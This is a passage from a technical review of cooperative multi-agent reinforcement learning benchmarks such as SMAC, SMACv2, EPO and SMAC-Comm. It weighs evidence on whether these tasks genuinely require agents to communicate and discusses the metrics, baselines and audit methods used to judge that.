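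The results at p = 0 and p = 1 were nearly the same until agents lost the action mask. Ellis and colleagues think the mask encourages agents to rate attacks highly because it blocks illegal ones. Suppose every agent prefers attacking lower-numbered enemies and prefers any attack to moving. With the mask, each agent shoots the lowest-numbered enemy in range, so agents standing near each other focus their fire without seeing anything. Without the mask, the same agents keep ordering attacks on enemy 1 and do nothing whenever it is out of range.

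The gap also depends on army size. It was small at five against five, probably because the agents were still struggling with more basic skills, and adding a sixth agent widened it.

Ellis and colleagues at one point describe p = 0 as the case where only the first agent to see an enemy can target it. If that were literally true, no message could let the other five shoot it, and part of the gap would be impossible to close. The results with the mask suggest otherwise, since a team with one possible shooter per enemy should have done much worse than a team with six. The rule is still worth checking in the code before treating the score at p = 1 as the target for a team with messages.

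Ellis and colleagues intend EPO to test implicit communication. Anyone reporting results on it should therefore say whether agents see their teammates' last actions, which is optional in SMAC.

### How much silence costs on SMACv2

Two groups have measured how much extra information helps on SMACv2 without EPO, and their results seem to disagree. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*AgentMixer*, 2024) gave MAPPO agents the full state during test fights. These agents did about as well as MAPPO agents with local observations, and Li and colleagues concluded that global information is not important for learning in SMACv2.

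Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *HiComm*, gave each agent all its teammates' observations instead, and found a clear benefit. They used the scenarios with five units a side and reported the team's return, which counts damage even in lost fights:

| Race and learner | No messages | HiComm's messages | All observations shared | Silent return as a share of full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, IPPO | 14.5 | 16.3 | 17.1 | 85% |
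| Protoss, MAPPO | 14.8 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 85% |
| Terran, IPPO | 14.4 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 84% |
| Terran, MAPPO | 13.6 | 15.6 | 16.4 | 83% |
| Zerg, IPPO | 11.4 | 13.5 | 14.3 | 80% |
| Zerg, MAPPO | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.9 | 83% |

HiComm is a communication method in which the receiver chooses a group of units to ask about, then a teammate to ask. The teammate picks the most relevant unit in the group and returns its raw observation of that unit. HiComm closed 62% to 73% of the performance gap between no communication and full sharing, while two earlier methods, CACOM and T2MAC, closed 15% to 46%. For Protoss with IPPO, each agent received about 10 KB per episode, compared with 248 KB under full sharing.

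The difference in metrics may explain part of the disagreement, since return and win rate can rank teams differently. The AgentMixer result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because agents with more inputs can be harder to train. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the Multi-Agent Transformer, whose agents act on everyone's information, won 48% to 63% of fights with five units a side. Their own method, AgentMixer, uses only local observations at test time and won 66% to 71%. If teams with only local observations can beat teams with everyone's information, the better-informed teams are far from their best, and a tie between the two is little evidence of what the information is worth. The HiComm table is more direct evidence of a benefit, although it gives no spread between runs.

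On these figures, silent teams already earn at least four fifths of what full sharing earns. A new communication method can therefore gain at most 2.6 to 2.9 points of return over a silent PPO team, and ordinary improvements in training could raise return by as much.

Zhao and colleagues found a much larger gap on CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated computer network in which they trained six attackers against a fixed defence. Each attacker gradually learns about the machines in its own part of the network. With MAPPO, the silent team scored 990 and the sharing team 2,110. But the silent IPPO team scored 1,436 with the same observations, so at least 446 points of MAPPO's 1,120-point gap come from its failure to learn a better silent policy. Any gain from messages should therefore be compared with the silent IPPO team.

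### Shorter sight and hidden health bars

Reducing what agents see does not reliably create a need to communicate. In *GlobeDiff*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut the sight range from 9 to 3, and MAPPO's win rate fell by only 0.03. They describe the test as using SMACv2, but in a caption it is labelled as original SMAC, where the sight range is uniformly nine. They conclude that local observations still contain enough information. The action mask may be part of the reason, because an agent can infer from it which enemies are within shooting range even when it cannot see that far.

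Yang and colleagues removed enemy unit types and hit points from every agent's observations in both SMAC and SMACv2. Their method, GlobeDiff, trains a diffusion model (a network that turns random noise step by step into a plausible sample) to guess the full state. The model uses an agent's own recent observations on the modified SMAC maps and the whole team's on the modified SMACv2 maps. Over three seeds, GlobeDiff beat the other methods on most maps.

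These maps are harder, but they test inference more than communication. If no agent can see an enemy's health, teammates can report only indirect evidence, such as the number of shots they have fired at that enemy. On the modified SMACv2 maps, MAPPO with access to every agent's observations sometimes did worse than ordinary MAPPO, so combining such clues seems to matter more than having access to them.

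### SMAC-Comm

The maps in SMAC-Comm are designed to make agents communicate. The suite has four fights that were also used in the NDQ experiments. In 1o_10b_vs_1r and 1o_2r_vs_4r, only the Overseer knows where the enemy is. In 5z_vs_1ul and bane_vs_hM (Banelings against a Hydralisk and a Medivac), the main difficulty is timing the attack.

Jo, Lee and Han (2026), in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method S2Q on all four maps with five seeds. S2Q trains several monotonic team values, each trained to find the best joint action that the earlier ones have not picked, so the team keeps trying good alternatives and can switch if one proves better. For SMAC-Comm they added a learned message and compared the result with QMIX, QMIX given similar messages, QMIX given all observations, and five communication methods, including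 NDQ.

S2Q with messages gained most on 5z_vs_1ul and bane_vs_hM, but merely matched the other methods on 1o_2r_vs_4r, where the missing information is easiest to identify. Jo and colleagues attribute the gains to the additional team values, because QMIX with similar messages did worse. A high average on SMAC-Comm can therefore come from better exploration or a better choice among joint actions. To show that its messages carry needed facts, a method has to do well on the Overseer maps.

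S2Q also averaged a 73% win rate on six standard SMAC maps without messages at test time, against 44% for QMIX. But this QMIX baseline was weak. With Hu and colleagues' common settings, QMIX averaged about 92% on the same maps, although the training budgets may differ.

To test what agents learn from the messages they receive, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how accurately each agent on a team with an Overseer could estimate the enemy's position after 2 million training steps. Agents that received every teammate's observation still made large errors, even though their inputs included the Overseer's view of the enemy. Bae and colleagues attribute these errors to the redundant information that came with it. Under some of the methods that send different messages to different agents, some agents estimated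 the position much more accurately than others.

Bae and colleagues' own method, LMAC, uses a language model to write the communication protocol as ordinary code before training begins. Given a description of the task and of each number in the observations, the model specifies what each agent should send. A separate network then estimates the state from each agent's history and messages. The language model revises the code twice, first to help agents recover missing facts and then to even out the information different agents have. QMIX then trains the agents with the finished protocol. They report lower errors in estimating the enemy's position and better performance than earlier communication methods.

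This measurement is useful for any team with messages. A builder who knows which fact an agent is missing can train a small network to predict it from that agent's history, with and without the messages. If the messages do not improve the prediction, the agent is not getting the fact from them. If the prediction improves but the return does not, the agents either are not using the fact or never needed it.

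### An audit of 37 scenarios

The audit by Tessera and colleagues, cited earlier for its finding on memory, also measures coordination and the flow of information between agents. They trained IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without a recurrent network and with ten seeds per scenario, but left MAPPO out on Overcooked V1, where every agent already sees the whole kitchen. They then computed four main measures from the trained agents' behaviour, writing I(X; Y | Z) for the information that X gives about Y beyond what Z already gives:

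- The memory gap is the return of the agents with a recurrent network minus the return of those without one. A scenario passes if the gap is statistically significant and the agents' memory helps predict their actions.
- Private information flow is I(τ_i ; u_j | τ_j). It asks whether agent i's history helps predict agent j's action beyond what j's own history predicts.
- Action coupling is I(u_i ; u_j | o_i, o_j), where o is an agent's current observation. It asks whether two agents' simultaneous actions are linked beyond what their current observations explain.
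- Directed action information asks whether agent i's history up to the previous step helps predict j's current action beyond j's own history up to that step.

To allow for estimation error, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within every episode and recomputed the last three measures. A scenario passed if the real value was higher than the average shuffled one. The table gives the number of scenarios that passed:

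| Benchmark | Memory gap | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE, small movement and signalling tasks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, SMAC maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax, robots with one agent per body part | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
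| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1, whole kitchen visible | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2, with hidden information | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All 37 | 16 (43%) | 26 (70%) | 24 (65%) | 30 (81%) |

All 12 StarCraft-like SMAX maps passed the memory test, which seems to conflict with the finding that agents can win many SMAC fights without using their observations. The difference between the simulators may explain this, but another possible reason is that recurrent agents can count time steps. An open-loop policy needs no other memory, and a memoryless agent can't follow such a policy unless it receives the step number. Adding the step number to the memoryless agents' inputs would show whether the recurrent agents remember hidden facts or only count steps.

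Private information flow is the measure closest to meaningful partial observability, but its true value is zero for every silent team, including one that badly needs to communicate. A decentralised agent j chooses u_j from its own history τ_j and its own random draws, so once τ_j is known, nothing agent i has seen can improve the prediction of u_j. The value is also zero for agents with a message channel, because the messages they receive are observations and become part of τ_j.

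The positive results must then come from estimation. The estimator has to account for everything in j's history from a limited sample, and a teammate's similar observations can partly supply whatever it misses. Hanabi fits this explanation, because the audit found no private information flow there even though only teammates can see a player's cards.

Tessera and colleagues report that 1 of 5 layouts passed on this measure in Overcooked V1 and 9 of 11 passed in V2, whose designers deliberately hid information from some agents. They take this as support for the measure. The SMACv2-style maps passed no more often than the SMAC maps, and they suggest that the redesign may not have increased the flow of information between agents as intended. Given the problem above, and with only three SMACv2-style maps, the SMAC comparison is weak evidence about either version.

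The measure would make sense for a team whose agents receive everyone's observations, such as the sharing team described earlier, because they can act on what their teammates see. In such a team, if adding agent i's history to τ_j helps predict j's action, agent i has seen something that changes j's choice. Comparing returns would still be necessary to find out whether the change helps the team.

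The other two measures can also mislead. Two agents' actions can be linked because both remember the same earlier event, or both count steps, without either responding to the other. Directed action information can be positive because i's past helps predict what j is about to see. The pass mark is also low, since when there is no real dependence, an estimate would still beat the average of its shuffled copies about half the time. The audit then takes the highest value over all agents and training set-ups, which makes a chance pass more likely unless the shuffled values go through the same selection.

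Tessera and colleagues did not train any value-factorisation method, and they acknowledge that other algorithms might behave differently. For example, they found no memory gap in Hanabi, but this may only mean that PPO made poor use of memory there. The memory gap is still the most useful part of the audit because it compares returns instead of estimating information from samples.

### Teams that agree instead of observing

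A year earlier, several of the same researchers had argued in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* that trained teams often succeed through arbitrary agreements between agents. Their main evidence comes from a small prediction game. Four agents each choose an action at every step and also guess what the others will choose. They see only what their two neighbours did at the previous step, and the team earns more when the guesses are right. The researchers compared agents with and without memory, and also blind versions of both that received no observations at all:

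| Agents | Trained together | After fixed-policy agents replaced two of the four |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| With memory, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Without memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents do well because the team can settle on predictable actions, so each agent can guess what its teammates will do. This fails as soon as two members stop following the agreed actions. The researchers then trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions, from a random starting point in each episode. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycles, those without memory did worse, and blind agents failed.

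The drop to between 4 and 5 means that we cannot tell from a high score whether agents use what they see. It does not mean that the original teams were bad at their task, because an agreement is a good solution if the same agents always work together, and the no-message optimum includes it. A similar pattern appeared in MaBrax, where blind agents without a step counter earned substantial returns in some configurations.

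A builder can train several teams from different seeds and mix their members, so that agents play with unfamiliar partners. A large drop in score means that each team relied on its own conventions. The drop is harder to interpret for teams that communicate, because a message code is itself a convention, and agents from different teams may not share one.

### Which test to use

The most informative tasks for testing messages are those where agents demonstrably earn less reward without communicating. Among the StarCraft tests, EPO and the Overseer maps come closest to this. Running a new method on EPO at p = 1 as well as p = 0 helps to show whether its gains come from using information better or from fighting better.

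The table below gives what each test can support. The last column assumes that the baseline had equal tuning and training time.

| Test | What it measures | Does silence suffice? | What a gain would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | Learning tactics for a fixed fight | Yes on many maps, even without observations | Better training or exploration |
| SMACv2 | Reacting to random armies and starts | Mostly; silent PPO teams earned 80% to 85% of the full-sharing return | Better use of an agent's own observations |
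| EPO at p = 0, without the action mask | Choosing targets when one agent sees each enemy | Unknown; silent baselines do badly | Use of teammates' knowledge, if the gain is much smaller at p = 1 |
| SMAC-Comm, Overseer maps | Passing on the enemy's position | Probably not; the fighters can only search | Messages that deliver a needed fact |
| SMAC-Comm, other two maps | Timing a joint attack | Unknown | Better coordination, with or without new information |
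| Yang and colleagues' modified maps | Inferring enemy types and health | Unknown; nobody sees the hidden facts directly | Better inference from indirect clues |
| Sensor task | Passing on one bit | No; 12.5 per step against 15 | The value of that bit |
| Two-agent hallway | Agreeing on when to arrive | Yes; a plan to arrive at step 4 always wins | Easier learning |
| Hanabi | Informing partners through hints and play | Not if "silence" rules out hints and signals through play | Better signalling within the rules |
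| Prediction game with fixed partners | Working out a partner's habits | Yes, but blind agents fail | Use of memory and observations |
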